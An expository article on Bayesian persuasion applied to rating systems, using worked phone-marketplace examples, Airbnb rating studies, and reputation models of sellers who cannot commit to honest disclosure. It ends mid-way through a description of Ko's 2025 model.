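# Designing ratings from past performance: Bayesian persuasion in repeated markets

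## The rating problem: who knows what, and what persuasion means

A rating system collects reports on sellers' past performance and summarizes them for later buyers, for example as a star average, a badge or a credit score. These systems exist because sellers usually know more about their goods than buyers do, and because most buyers will never meet the same seller again. Economists study the design of ratings with a theory called Bayesian persuasion, which describes how much someone who controls information should let a rational person learn in order to influence that person's actions.

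*Dynamic Persuasion* (Arcaklioglu and Eksin, 2026) uses an online marketplace for refurbished phones as its setting. A good phone has a healthy battery, original parts and no hidden water damage. The *seller* knows the condition of each phone before listing it, and stays in the market for a long time. Each *buyer* trades once, cares only about that trade and cannot check the phone beforehand. The platform is the *designer*; in other markets, a credit bureau or a certifier has this role. The designer keeps the *record*, meaning everything it has stored about the seller's past sales, claims and reviews. It also chooses the *rating policy*, a rule fixed in advance that determines what buyers see for each possible record.

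Actual rating policies differ a good deal. According to eBay's help page *Seller ratings*, buyers see the percentage of positive feedback, the number of people who left it, and star averages for four aspects of the service, such as the accuracy of the description. Airbnb adds a badge to its ratings. According to its page *What's required to be a Superhost*, the badge goes to hosts who have an overall rating of 4.8 or more, cancel less than 1% of reservations, answer 90% of new messages within 24 hours, and have hosted at least 10 reservations (or 3 that add up to 100 nights). Airbnb checks every three months, based on the previous twelve months. A guest who looks only at the badge can't distinguish a host rated 4.7 from one rated 3.9.

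The most open policy is the *full public record*, which shows every buyer everything. Whether it is the best policy depends on whom the designer wants to help and how the seller responds.

### One phone, one buyer

*Persuasion for the Long Run* (Best and Quigley, 2017) gives an example that can be solved by hand. A phone is worth 3 to the buyer if its quality is high and 1 if it is low. The price is fixed at 2, so the buyer gains 1 from a high-quality phone and loses 1 on a low-quality one. The seller earns 1 from any sale. Quality is high with probability 1/3.

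That 1/3 is the buyer's *prior*, the probability of high quality before any message or rating arrives. The probability afterwards is the *posterior*, and Bayes' rule gives it:

Pr(high | message) = Pr(message | high) × Pr(high) / Pr(message)

With a posterior of μ, the buyer expects to gain μ − (1 − μ) = 2μ − 1 from buying. The buyer therefore buys if μ is at least 1/2. (At exactly 1/2 either choice is as good, and the usual convention is that the buyer buys.)

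Suppose the designer can see the phone's quality and takes a commission on each sale, so it wants what the seller wants. If it stays silent, the posterior equals the prior of 1/3, which is too low for buyers to buy, and nothing sells. If it always tells the truth, the good third of the phones sell. But it can also recommend every good phone and a random half of the bad ones. It then recommends a phone with probability 1/3 + (1/2 × 2/3) = 2/3. Half of the recommended phones are good, so the posterior is exactly 1/2, and buyers follow the recommendation.

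| Designer's rule | Share of phones sold (also the seller's average gain) | Posterior after "buy" | Buyers' average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | no such message | 0 |
| Truth | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Recommend all good phones and half the bad | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 |

The buyers know the rule and why the designer chose it, so they are not being fooled. They do as well by following the advice as by ignoring it. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), which set out the theory in this form, makes the same point with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The judge knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty, yet the prosecutor can choose an investigation that leads the judge to convict 60% of them.

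The last column of the table matters as much as the second. Under the third rule, the seller takes the buyers' whole gain, and the two gains still add up to 2/3, as they do under truth. A certifier working for buyers would choose truth. The theory can be used to find the best rule for a given aim, but not to decide whether that aim is a good one.

### Why the limit is two-thirds

No rule can do better than the third one, because posteriors, weighted by the probability of each message, must average to the prior. The probability of a message times the posterior that follows it is the probability that the message arrives *and* the phone is good. Adding these products over all messages gives the total probability that the phone is good, which is the prior. In the example, 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3.

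Kamenica and Gentzkow call a set of posteriors with this property *Bayes plausible*. They also prove the converse, that for any posteriors that average to the prior, some disclosure rule produces them. To find the chance that the rule sends a given message about a good phone, multiply the posterior probability that the phone is good by the probability of the message, then divide by the prior probability that the phone is good. For "buy" that is (1/2 × 2/3) / (1/3) = 1. The same calculation for a bad phone gives (1/2 × 2/3) / (2/3) = 1/2. The designer can therefore choose the posteriors first and work out the messages afterward.

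Every sale requires a posterior of at least 1/2, and the average posterior over all phones is 1/3, so at most 2/3 of phones can sell.

A graph gives the same answer and also works for harder problems. It plots the seller's expected payoff against the buyer's posterior, which in this example gives a step function equal to 0 below 1/2 and 1 from there on. If a rule splits the prior into two posteriors, it earns the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining the two corresponding points on the graph. Truthful rating joins (0, 0) to (1, 1), so it earns 1/3 at the prior of 1/3. The better rule joins (0, 0) to (1/2, 1) and earns 2/3. The *concave envelope* is the smallest concave function that never falls below the graph, and its height at the prior is the most that any rule can earn. In this example it equals 2μ up to μ = 1/2 and 1 afterwards. Aumann and Maschler used the same construction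 earlier for repeated games, as Kamenica and Gentzkow acknowledge.

The designer gains from persuasion only where the envelope lies above the graph, which in this market means a prior above 0 and below 1/2. At a prior of 0.6, for example, every phone would sell without a rating, and revealing each phone's quality would only lose the seller the sales of the 40% that are bad.

A second route to the answer goes through *obedience*, the condition that a buyer who gets the advice to buy, or not to buy, finds it best to comply. Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, explain why a designer loses nothing by sending only advice of this kind: each message leads to some action anyway, so one may as well label the message with the action. Let h be the chance that the designer recommends a good phone and l the chance that it recommends a bad one. A buyer obeys "buy" if

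(1/3) × h − (2/3) × l ≥ 0, that is, if l ≤ h/2.

Sales are h/3 + 2l/3, which is highest at h = 1 and l = 1/2. The advice not to buy is then worth taking, since only bad phones receive it. The conditions and the objective are linear in h and l, so a computer can solve much larger versions as linear programs.

A real platform rarely sees quality directly. It sees reviews, which are often wrong or missing, and returns and warranty claims reveal only some defects. When reviews sometimes misreport quality or honesty, economists call it *imperfect monitoring*. The theory can still handle this because, as Kamenica and Gentzkow point out, the unknown "state" can stand for the most informative signal the sender can produce. For a rating designer, that signal is the record, and a rating policy is a way of blurring it.

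Suppose all of a seller's phones are of the same quality, good with probability 1/3, and the record holds one review that is right four times in five. A good review raises the posterior to 2/3, and a bad one lowers it to 1/9. If the designer shows buyers the review, they buy 40% of the time, which is how often the review is good. Under the best policy, the designer recommends every seller with a good review and two in seven of those with a bad one, and buyers buy 4/7 of the time, about 57%. Noise in the record lowers the maximum from 67% because the designer can no longer push any buyer's posterior to zero.

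### Commitment

All of this depends on *commitment*, the designer's ability to fix a rule for disclosing information and have buyers believe that the designer follows it. The designer must announce the rule before chance determines the quality, and the message goes out after that. Bayesian persuasion means using this commitment to choose what a rational receiver will learn, in order to influence what the receiver does.

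The example fails without commitment. Suppose the seller knows the quality and can say either "buy" or "don't buy". If buyers followed the advice, the seller would say "buy" about every phone. The advice would then carry no information, so the posterior would return to 1/3 and buyers would stop following it. As Best and Quigley note, nobody follows the seller's advice in any equilibrium of the one-shot game. Kamenica and Gentzkow show more generally that a sender with commitment does at least as well as under any other form of communication, so 2/3 is also an upper bound for a seller without commitment in a single sale.

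The assumption is more realistic for a rating designer than for a salesman. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of an agency that chooses a scoring procedure for hospitals. A platform that publishes its criteria and applies them by software also comes close to meeting the assumption, but may not meet it fully. Airbnb states its thresholds to the decimal, yet reserves the right to withhold the badge from hosts with "high review removal rates" without giving a number for "high". *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment* (2026) distinguishes two ways a policy can fall short: the receiver may be unable to see it, and it may not fully bind the party that announced it. Many platforms probably have both problems to some degree.

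### What changes when the record grows

The phone example ends after one sale. Bergemann and Morris list a static setting among the assumptions behind their argument, but that assumption doesn't hold in a marketplace, where sales are repeated.

First, the seller responds to the rating. In the example, chance determines quality, but a real seller decides whether to test the battery. Suppose making a phone good costs the seller 0.7 and buyers cannot see whether the seller has done so. If the designer tells the truth, only good phones sell, so the seller pays the 0.7 and keeps 0.3. Under the rule that recommends half of the bad phones, a bad phone earns 0.5 on average at no extra cost, so the seller stops making good ones. The rule that was best for a fixed prior therefore lowers the prior probability of a good phone to zero. Buyers foresee this, and sales fall to zero.

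*Moral hazard* arises because the rated party's effort or honesty is hidden, so something must motivate it. *Adverse selection* is the separate problem that sellers differ in ways buyers cannot see, such as how careful or skilled they are. *Career concerns*, the motive to work now so that the market will think better of one's ability later, involve both problems. In *Motivational Ratings*, Hörner and Lambert (2020) start from the observation that ratings motivate the people they describe as well as inform the people who read them, and look for the rating that draws out the most effort.

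Sales also produce the next reviews. eBay invites ratings for items that people have bought, so a phone that nobody buys gets no review. Suppose reviews are accurate and every buyer leaves one. In the example, there are then no reviews under silence, and buyers' belief that a phone is good stays at 1/3 forever. Under truth, only good phones are reviewed. The rule that sells two-thirds of the phones produces twice as many reviews as truth, and half of them are bad. The designer's choice of what to show buyers today therefore affects what information will be available to show later, and the designer may learn most from a policy that today's buyers would rather not face.

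Even where the platform can bind itself to a rating policy, the seller still writes the listing, and nothing binds the seller to describe a worn battery as worn. Arcaklioglu and Eksin argue that in many lasting relationships the receiver cannot verify the sender's strategy and judges each claim by past conduct. The seller then has to earn credibility by giving up sales now in order to be believed later. Many models make this easier by assuming buyers think the seller might be a *commitment type*, who can behave in only one fixed way, such as always describing phones honestly. An ordinary seller may then find it worthwhile to imitate that type. How far the fear of a bad review can replace real commitment depends on what the designer lets future buyers see.

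Finally, buyers may remember old ratings. Suppose again that a seller's phones are all of one quality, and that the designer knows that quality and applies the two-thirds rule afresh each quarter. A buyer who sees only the current rating buys with probability 2/3. A buyer who also remembers last quarter's rating knows that a single "don't buy" means the seller is bad, so she buys only after two recommendations in a row. The probability of that is 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/4) = 1/2. With each further quarter she remembers, the probability falls towards 1/3, the same as under truthful ratings. Hörner and Lambert (2015), in an early draft of *Motivational Ratings*, likewise found that the details of the best system depend on whether the market has access to previous ratings. The designer in the phone market could keep the probability at 2/3 by tossing the coin once for each seller and repeating the result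 every quarter, but then the rating could never respond to a new review.

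## Start from the best rating that is issued only once

The phone example had only two qualities, good and bad. Most goods vary by degree, so a designer has to decide how many grades to use and where to put the cutoffs between them.

Suppose the quality of a platform's listings is uniform between 0 and 1, and every buyer has an outside option worth 0.6. Both values are net of the price, which is the same for all listings. A buyer takes a listing if its expected quality, given the rating, is at least 0.6. If the platform publishes exact quality, the top 40% of listings sell. Those listings are worth 0.8 on average, 0.2 more than the outside option, so the average gain over all buyers is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08.

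Now suppose the platform gives a single top grade to everything above 0.2. The average quality within that grade is exactly 0.6, so buyers accept it and 80% of listings sell. Buyers gain nothing on average, because their losses on listings between 0.2 and 0.6 cancel their gains on the better ones. No rating can lead to more sales, because any larger group of listings would average below 0.6.

| Rating | Share of listings sold | Buyers' average gain |
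|---|---|---|
| Exact quality | 40% | 0.08 |
| Top grade above 0.6 | 40% | 0.08 |
| Top grade above 0.4 | 60% | 0.06 |
| Top grade above 0.2 | 80% | 0 |

Giving the same grade to different qualities is called *pooling*. A cutoff that is too low harms buyers here, but pooling alone does not, since a badge for everything above 0.6 serves them as well as exact scores do.

### When buyers have different alternatives

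Real buyers have different outside options. Let H(m) be the share of buyers who would choose a listing with expected quality m. If outside options were uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, H(m) would equal m, and 50% of listings would sell under every rating. Coarse grades would attract more buyers to mediocre listings but lose the same number for excellent ones.

It is more plausible that most buyers have middling alternatives and few have very good or very bad ones. H is then S-shaped, steep in the middle and flat at both ends. With such a curve, the rating that sells the most discloses exact quality up to a cutoff c and pools everything above it. Economists call this *upper censorship*. If m* is the average quality above the cutoff and h is the slope of H, the best cutoff satisfies

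H(m*) − H(c) = h(m*) × (m* − c).

The left side is the gain from adding one more listing to the top grade, which raises that listing's chance of a sale from H(c) to H(m*). The right side is the loss, since the added listing lowers the grade's average quality and every other listing in the grade then loses some buyers.

For example, if quality is still uniform but the density of outside options rises in a straight line from 0 to a peak at 0.5, then falls back to 0 at 1, the best cutoff is about 0.23. A listing just above it has a 70% chance of a sale, compared with 10% under full disclosure. Total sales rise from 50% to 55%, while buyers' average gain falls by about a fifth, from 0.146 to 0.118. Unlike in the first example, buyers still gain something from the rating.

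### Airbnb's five stars

*What's in an Airbnb Five-Star Rating?* (Decker, 2022) applies this model to actual ratings. In December 2019, Airbnb had 714,393 US listings with three or more ratings. The average rating was 4.83, and over 71% of the listings showed five stars, partly because Airbnb then rounded the displayed averages to the nearest half star. A listing with 4.75 therefore looked the same as one with 4.98. Hotel ratings on Booking.com were much more spread out.

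In Decker's interpretation, five stars is the pooled top grade, and the ratings from 1 to 4.5 stars disclose quality below the cutoff. The theory can also explain the contrast with Booking.com. A booking site gains little by blurring a hotel's quality because travelers can look up the same hotel on TripAdvisor or Google, whereas Airbnb's ratings are often the only ones available for a private apartment.

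The estimates cover 56 US travel destinations in 2018 and 2019, which had about 56% of Airbnb's US listings. In the model, Airbnb chooses the rating policy and the price level. Hosts decide which properties to list and how much effort to put into them, and travelers choose between Airbnb, a hotel and staying at home. Decker assumes that Airbnb picked the most profitable policy in each market, then infers the distribution of quality that best fits the prices, market shares and five-star shares in the data. The model can then be used to predict what would have happened if ratings had been fully revealing.

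| Group | Effect of Airbnb's ratings over two years, compared with full disclosure |
|---|---|
| Travelers | −$288 million |
| Hotels (revenue) | −$68 million |
| Airbnb (profit) | +$18 million |
| All hosts (profit) | +$103 million |
| Hosts above the cutoff but below the five-star average | +$849 million |
| Hosts above the five-star average | −$747 million |

The largest effect is the transfer between hosts. Mediocre hosts gain from sharing a grade with excellent ones, who lose bookings because guests can't pick them out. Full disclosure would make each booked night worth about 3.5% more to travelers. Only about a ninth of that gain would come from hosts working harder. The rest would come from better choices by guests, who now book mediocre places or pass over excellent ones because both show five stars.

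The cutoff again matters more than the number of grades. Decker also simulated a rating with only two grades, holding prices and the set of listings fixed. The version best for Airbnb gives the high grade to 74% of listings. The version best for travelers gives it to 27% and provides more than half of the benefit of full disclosure. Decker estimates that removing ratings altogether would be far worse for everyone on the platform, because many bad listings would join, travelers would stay away and Airbnb could not operate.

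Trust in these numbers rests mostly on the assumption that Airbnb's ratings maximize its profit. The model reproduces the five-star shares well, but Decker chose its parameters partly to match them, so the good fit is weak evidence. Guests who dislike giving low ratings would produce a similar share of five-star listings. Decker answers that Airbnb influences guests' ratings by threatening to remove hosts with low averages, which leads hosts to leave notes asking for five stars. That seems right, but it doesn't show that Airbnb set the cutoff at the level the model predicts. Airbnb also began switching to averages with two decimals in late 2019, a step toward the disclosure that should cost it money. The model also leaves out written reviews and the Superhost badge, which guests can use to tell five-star listings apart, so the true loss to travelers is probably smaller.

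### Ratings that also have to motivate

Many certifiers issue ratings mainly to encourage effort, which is a side issue in Decker's results. *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard* (Saeedi and Shourideh, 2023) studies sellers whose hidden effort makes high quality more likely but not certain. The designer sees the resulting quality and grades it by a rule announced in advance. Buyers then pay what they expect the good to be worth.

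A seller cares about the price to expect at each level of quality, which Saeedi and Shourideh call the *interim price*. With uniform quality and a single cutoff at 0.2, for instance, the interim price is 0.1 for quality below the cutoff and 0.6 for quality above it. They prove that a designer can produce any schedule of interim prices that rises with quality, as long as the prices have the same average as the true values and are a less spread-out version of them. The designer can therefore choose the prices first and then find a rating that produces them, much as the designer in the phone example could start from the posteriors.

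In the paper's example, a certifier charges every seller the same fee and wants to maximize revenue. Average quality equals effort, a. Effort costs half the sellers a² and the other half 0.625a². Under full disclosure, the two groups choose efforts of 0.5 and 0.8 and earn 0.25 and 0.4 before the fee. The certifier does best with a fee of 0.25, which both groups will pay. If it instead pools all qualities above 0.353, efforts fall to about 0.46 and 0.59, but the high-cost sellers are willing to pay 0.259. The revenue-maximizing rating pools a middle band of qualities and discloses those above and below it. It lowers average quality to about 0.52, from 0.65 under full disclosure.

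Disclosed and pooled intervals alternate because pooling has two opposing effects. It moves money from the best goods, which come mostly from low-cost sellers, to somewhat worse ones, and so toward high-cost sellers. This helps the designer because the fee can't exceed what high-cost sellers will pay. But pooling also weakens sellers' incentive to work, which comes from earning a better price for better quality. Where the incentive matters more, the designer discloses fully so that prices rise as steeply as possible. Where the transfer matters more, the designer would like prices to fall as quality rises, but a falling schedule is never the best overall, so the designer pools to keep the price flat. In the example, the incentive matters more at both ends of the scale and the transfer matters more in the middle.

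A designer who only wants the most effort from one kind of seller has a simpler problem. In a 2026 revision of the paper, Saeedi and Shourideh show that the answer depends on what effort does to the spread of results:

- If effort raises quality without changing its spread, full disclosure is best.
- If effort makes results more variable, as in research, the designer should pool the low results. This insures sellers against failure and encourages them to take risks.
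- If effort makes results more consistent, as in maintenance, the designer should pool the high results and disclose the low ones, so that carelessness shows.

They give Airbnb's compressed top ratings as an example of the last case. Cleaning an apartment is much like maintenance, so the pooling would make hosts more careful. That makes this explanation more favorable than Decker's. Decker's estimates can't show which explanation is right, because the model behind them assumes that effort raises the quality of all listings equally, which rules out the maintenance case.

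### When sellers can alter the evidence

None of the ratings so far needs a coin toss, but this can change if a seller can tamper with what the designer sees, for example by buying a few good reviews. Under the earlier cutoff of 0.2, a seller with a quality of 0.19 expects a price of 0.1, but would get 0.6 by appearing 0.01 better. If the cost of faking is the square of the gap, this fake costs 0.0001 and raises the price by 0.5. Sellers just below any sharp cutoff have the same incentive to cheat.

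For costs of this kind, the 2023 version of the paper shows that the best interim price has no jumps. The designer can achieve this by randomizing, for example by revealing a seller's exact quality with a probability that changes gradually with quality, and otherwise sending a generic grade. The expected price then changes gradually, so exaggerating quality slightly raises it only slightly. Under further assumptions about the distribution of quality, the best policy discloses intermediate results exactly and randomizes for the lowest and highest. Surprisingly, the range disclosed exactly gets wider as faking gets cheaper. The designer tolerates some faking because the price differences that tempt sellers to fake also motivate them to put in real effort.

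The case for randomizing depends on when sellers cheat. In the 2023 model, the seller sees the result and then decides whether to alter it. The 2026 revision studies "window dressing", where the seller divides effort in advance between real improvements and things that only look good to the rater. Under fairly broad conditions, the best rating for total welfare is a fixed rule that pools either the top scores or the bottom scores. If window dressing raises the average score more easily than real effort does, and also adds more to the spread of scores relative to the average, the designer should pool the top, because very high scores are then a poor sign of real effort. A platform worried about last-minute fake reviews therefore has a better reason to randomize its cutoffs than one worried about flattering photographs.

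### When pass/fail is best

The simplest rating has a single standard. Xiao (2024), in *Incentivizing Agents through Ratings*, asks when such a rating leads to the highest average quality. In this model, sellers differ in ability, which only they know. Each chooses a quality level and achieves it for certain, and the designer can't pay or fine them.

Suppose reaching quality q costs a seller of ability θ q²/(2θ). Under full disclosure, the seller chooses q = θ. But if failing earns nothing, the same seller will raise quality as high as 2θ to pass. A standard therefore leads some sellers to choose higher quality than they would under full disclosure, but causes others to give up.

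Which effect is larger depends on how many sellers have high ability. If abilities lie between 0 and 1 with density 2θ, so that high ability is common, full disclosure gives an average quality of 0.67. The best pass/fail test sets a standard of about 1.15, which leads a third of sellers to give up but raises average quality to 0.77. If the density is instead 2(1 − θ), so that high ability is rare, full disclosure gives a higher average quality (0.33) than the best pass/fail test (0.30).

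Xiao proves how the best rating without randomness depends on the distribution of ability. Pass/fail is best if the density of ability increases toward the top. If the density has a single peak in the middle, the designer should fail everyone below a standard and publish exact quality above it. If the density decreases, the designer should still publish exact quality above the standard, but set the standard low enough for every seller to meet. If the density has two peaks, the best rating can have two standards, as in a scale of fail, low pass and high pass. Pass/fail can remain best even when the designer can randomize, if abilities bunch ever more strongly toward the top. If only a few sellers have very high ability, a noisy test can do better.

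These results seem to conflict with Saeedi and Shourideh's finding that full disclosure often draws out the most effort, but luck explains the difference. In Xiao's model, a seller who tries to pass always does, so buyers who see a fail conclude that the seller didn't try, and they pay nothing. Where luck matters, careful sellers sometimes fail too, so buyers still pay something after a fail, and sellers have less reason to avoid one. Pass/fail tests therefore work better for things a seller fully controls, such as whether a phone has original parts, than for guests' impressions of a stay.

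### One grade, one decision

In all of these models, the seller chooses effort once, the designer issues one grade and buyers act on it. On a real platform, the seller chooses effort again before every sale, while the displayed average includes results from months or years ago. One careless week barely moves a long average, so the seller's incentive to work can weaken even if the cutoffs are in the right place.

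Buyers who remember earlier ratings weakened the two-thirds rule in the phone market, and they can also weaken a fixed cutoff if quality varies from quarter to quarter. Suppose the designer grades each quarter separately, and one host clears the cutoff in 95% of quarters and another in 75%. In most quarters both get the top grade and look the same. But the chance of getting the top grade in every quarter for three years is 54% for the first host and 3% for the second. A buyer who can see all twelve grades will learn much of what the designer meant each one to hide.

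## Measure how much credibility a full public record gives

So far, repeated sales have made the designer's job harder, because buyers who compare old ratings can work out what each one hides. But repeated sales also give sellers a reason to be honest, because buyers may not believe the next listing from a seller who oversells a phone today. If that reason were strong enough, a platform would not need to design ratings. It could publish every claim and review and let sellers earn their own credibility.

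To find out how far this works, Best and Quigley repeat the phone sale indefinitely. Each phone is again good with probability 1/3. Before each sale, the seller privately learns whether the phone is good and tells a new buyer either "buy" or "don't buy". The seller cannot commit to a rule for choosing the message. A buyer who buys then leaves a review, which reports the phone's quality correctly with probability p. All later buyers see every past message and review. The seller's patience is δ, the value today of earning 1 at the next sale.

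Buyers can punish the seller only by no longer believing the advice. Play then returns to the outcome of the one-shot game, where nobody follows the advice and nothing sells. Economists call this outcome *babbling*. The threat is credible because neither side can gain by changing its behavior alone.

### Fear supports honesty, but not the two-thirds rule

Suppose reviews are always correct, and buyers believe the seller until the first bad review and never again. A truthful seller earns 1/3 per sale on average. Lying about one bad phone brings in 1 now but loses the seller all later income, which is worth δ/(3(1 − δ)). So the seller has no incentive to lie if δ is at least 3/4.

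The seller would rather follow the rule that recommends half of the bad phones and earns 2/3, but no threat can sustain this rule, even with perfect reviews and unlimited patience. Best and Quigley explain why with a thought experiment. A seller who chooses at random between lying and telling the truth must find the two equally good, so each lie, which earns an extra 1 now, must reduce later sales by exactly 1. If this seller happens to tell the truth about every bad phone, the seller sells only good phones and earns at most 1/3 on average. Since the seller was indifferent at every step, no other sequence of lies and truths earns more. Lying under a full public record earns the seller nothing extra, and it leaves buyers worse off than honesty would.

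The general version of this result, for a seller facing any number of possible states, is

average gain ≤ the highest value, over all policies, of Σ Pr(state) × (lowest payoff from any message sent in that state).

In the phone market, a good phone always gets "buy", which earns the seller 1. A bad phone sometimes gets "buy" and sometimes "don't buy", and the lower of the two payoffs is 0, so the bound is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0 = 1/3. With commitment, the seller earns the average payoff in each state instead of the lowest, which gives 2/3 as before. Best and Quigley prove that a patient enough seller can reach the bound when reviews are perfect.

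The two formulas agree if the best policy under commitment sends only one message in each state. Apart from knife-edge cases, a seller without commitment can do as well as one with it only under this condition. Such a policy can still be vague. In the example where quality was spread evenly between 0 and 1, a single top grade for everything above 0.2 sold 80% of the listings. A seller who promises "above 0.2" can achieve the same, provided that reviewers can tell 0.19 from 0.21. Breaking the promise earns the seller 1 once but loses an average of 0.8 on every later listing, so the seller keeps it if δ is at least 5/9. A public record can therefore make a vague claim credible, but it can't let the seller profit from occasional lies.

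### When reviews are wrong

Errors in reviews make even honesty expensive. Suppose buyers respond to each bad review by ignoring the seller for a while, which costs the seller an amount L in lost income. A lie about a bad phone earns 1 and draws a bad review with probability p, so the threat works only if p × L is at least 1. The cheapest punishment that works is L = 1/p. But a good phone also draws a bad review with probability 1 − p, and its honest seller then loses the same 1/p. The average gain falls to

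1/3 × (1 − (1 − p)/p) = (2p − 1)/(3p).

This is 1/3 at p = 1 and about 0.296 at p = 0.9. Buyers' average gain falls to the same level, since they miss good phones while they are ignoring the seller. For a very patient seller, the punishment has to last for 3/(2p − 1) sales, on average, after each bad review:

| Share of reviews that are correct | Length of punishment (sales) | Share of time buyers believe the seller | Average gain, seller and buyers |
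|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 (never used) | 100% | 0.333 |
| 90% | 3.75 | 89% | 0.296 |
| 80% | 5 | 75% | 0.250 |
| 60% | 15 | 33% | 0.111 |

The seller also needs more patience as reviews become less accurate. The lowest δ that supports honesty rises from 0.75 with perfect reviews to 0.79 at p = 0.9 and 0.94 at p = 0.6.

With a full public record, buyers can't avoid most of this waste by judging the seller on a hundred reviews at a time, even though errors average out over that many. The seller would sometimes have so few bad reviews that one more made no difference, and would then recommend every phone. Buyers can count the reviews too, so they would stop believing the seller at those times. A buyer who sees the full record believes "buy" only if a bad review of this particular sale would cost the seller at least 1/p. Best and Quigley's solution is a "review aggregator", which hides the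 running count from buyers.

### A coin in a cup

The two-thirds rule fails without commitment because nobody can check a coin toss in the seller's head. A buyer who gets a bad phone after hearing "buy" can't tell whether the rule allowed that lie. Best and Quigley suggest making the toss checkable. The seller shakes a coin in a cup in front of the buyer, peeks at it and leaves it covered. The seller then learns the phone's quality and says "don't buy" only if the phone is bad and the coin shows tails. After deciding whether to buy, the buyer lifts the cup and records how the coin landed along with the review.

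When deciding, the buyer knows only that half of recommended phones are good, and so follows the advice. Afterwards, anyone can check whether the seller kept to the rule. If reviews are perfect, a patient seller always keeps to it, buyers never have to punish the seller, and the seller earns the full 2/3. If a random number between 0 and 1 replaces the coin, the same method can reproduce any policy that a seller who could commit in advance would want.

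When p is below 1, some waste remains. Buyers now overlook bad reviews on heads, when the rule allows a lie, but they still have to punish them on tails, even though some of those reviews are mistakes about good phones. In the example, the seller's average gain is 2/3 − (1 − p)/(6p), which at p = 0.9 is 0.648, close to the full 2/3. The coin doesn't help a policy of complete honesty, which involves no randomness and still earns only 0.296.

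Best and Quigley point out that cryptography can already fix a random number now and reveal it later, and a platform could easily run such a scheme without knowing anything about phones. Whether a platform should want to is less clear, since the two-thirds rule leaves buyers no better off.

### Sellers who might be bound to a rule

So far, buyers have been certain that they face an ordinary seller, who lies whenever lying is profitable. Suppose instead that they think there is a 1% chance the seller is a commitment type, who always recommends every good phone and 45% of the bad ones. If buyers were sure they faced this type, they would follow its advice, because a recommended phone would have a 53% chance of being good. The commitment type would then sell 63% of its phones.

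An ordinary seller can copy this behavior. While buyers expect something clearly different, each sale tends to raise the probability they give to the type, but they can keep expecting something different for only a limited number of sales. After that, they treat the seller almost as they would treat the type. A patient seller hardly cares about the sales lost at the start. Fudenberg and Levine (1992), in *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed*, bound what such a seller can earn in any equilibrium. As the seller becomes more patient, the upper and lower bounds both approach the most the seller could earn by publicly committing to a strategy. The result requires that different strategies leave statistically different records, and that buyers consider a wide enough range of types possible.

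*Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* (Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2022) applies this to persuasion. In the phone market, a very patient seller earns at least about 0.63 if buyers think the seller might be the type that lies about 45% of bad phones, and close to 2/3 if that type lies about nearly half of them. A small doubt about who the seller is can thus raise the seller's payoff to almost twice the earlier cap of 1/3. This is puzzling, because an ordinary seller who lies at random must still be indifferent between lying and telling the truth, and that indifference wiped out the gains before.

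Mathevet and colleagues resolve the puzzle by computing the equilibria that are best for the seller, in a model where later buyers learn the true state in every period. Call the probability that buyers give to the commitment type the seller's *reputation*. Admitting that a phone is bad raises it, and recommending a bad phone lowers it. Over a wide middle range, this difference in reputation is enough to keep the seller indifferent while buyers go on following the advice, so no sales go to waste. At low reputations the seller has too little to lose, and buyers must again punish lies in ways that destroy trade. At very high reputations the seller cashes in by recommending every phone, and buyers still believe it. With growing patience, both of these outer ranges shrink to nothing, and the ordinary seller's rate of lying about bad phones approaches 50%, the best rate under commitment. (The proof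 assumes that sellers with better reputations lie more, which held in nearly all of the computations for patient sellers.)

### Why reputations fade

The ordinary seller lies slightly more often than the type, so a long record eventually distinguishes them. If the type lies about 45% of bad phones and the ordinary seller about 50%, each admission multiplies the odds that the seller is the type by 0.55/0.5 = 1.1, and each lie multiplies them by 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. An ordinary seller averages one admission and one lie for every two bad phones, which together lower the odds by 1%, so the odds halve about every 138 bad phones. If the type lies only 20% of the time, the factors are 1.6 and 0.4, and the odds halve after about three bad phones.

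Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, prove that such decay is unavoidable. Under imperfect public monitoring, nobody can permanently keep a reputation for behavior that would not be an equilibrium if buyers knew whom they faced. Here monitoring is imperfect even when every review is right, because the record contains the seller's messages but not the probabilities behind them. Once the reputation has gone, the cap of 1/3 returns. (The economist Mehmet Ekmekci has shown that a rating which hides part of the record can prevent this.)

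The decay is consistent with Fudenberg and Levine's result, which concerns the seller's income with later sales discounted. A patient seller can earn a great deal before the reputation is gone. The amount depends on how often the seller can lie without losing reputation, which Mathevet and colleagues express in a formula. With the 20% type, about two admissions make up for one lie, so the seller can lie about roughly a third of the bad phones and earns about 0.56 on average. With the 45% type, the average is 0.65.

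For any fixed level of patience, a seller does poorly by imitating a type whose rate of lying is too close to 50%. If the type lied about 49% of bad phones, admitting to a bad phone would raise the odds by only 2%, which is little reward. Buyers would have to go back to punishing lies by withholding trade, and the seller's income would fall back toward 1/3. In computations with δ at 0.9 and 0.95, sellers with reputations up to 0.85 did better imitating a type who lied 20% of the time than one who lied 30%.

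These results require buyers to believe that the seller may be an odd type who lies at a fixed rate even when lying more would be profitable. A completely honest type is easier to imagine, but imitating one in the phone market guarantees the seller only about 1/3. This is still better than the guarantee without commitment types, when babbling forever is also an equilibrium and the seller might earn nothing. In *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2022), the honest type announces an action and then carries it out whenever it is feasible. Buyers see only the current announcement and whether the seller kept earlier promises, a much shorter record than a full history. The 2020 version shows that a patient player can earn a high payoff from such a reputation when others are unsure which actions are feasible.

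The model in *Trust and Betrayals* (Pei 2019) has no committed types. Every seller gains from betraying buyers, but some gain more than others, and only the seller knows how much. The highest income a seller can reach depends on buyers' uncertainty only through the smallest gain from betrayal that buyers think possible.

### When buyers doubt a real commitment

A platform that follows its announced policy can still lose buyers' trust. In *Persuasion in the Long Run*, Ko (2025) studies a seller who commits to a policy that buyers don't fully believe. Buyers compare the policy with one alternative, in which each message is equally frequent but unrelated to quality. They start by believing the announcement. Each new buyer then calculates the *Bayes factor*, which is the probability of the record under the alternative divided by its probability under the announced policy. If the factor rises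 above a threshold α, buyers switch to believing the alternative and ignore the messages. They switch back if the inverse of the factor rises above α.
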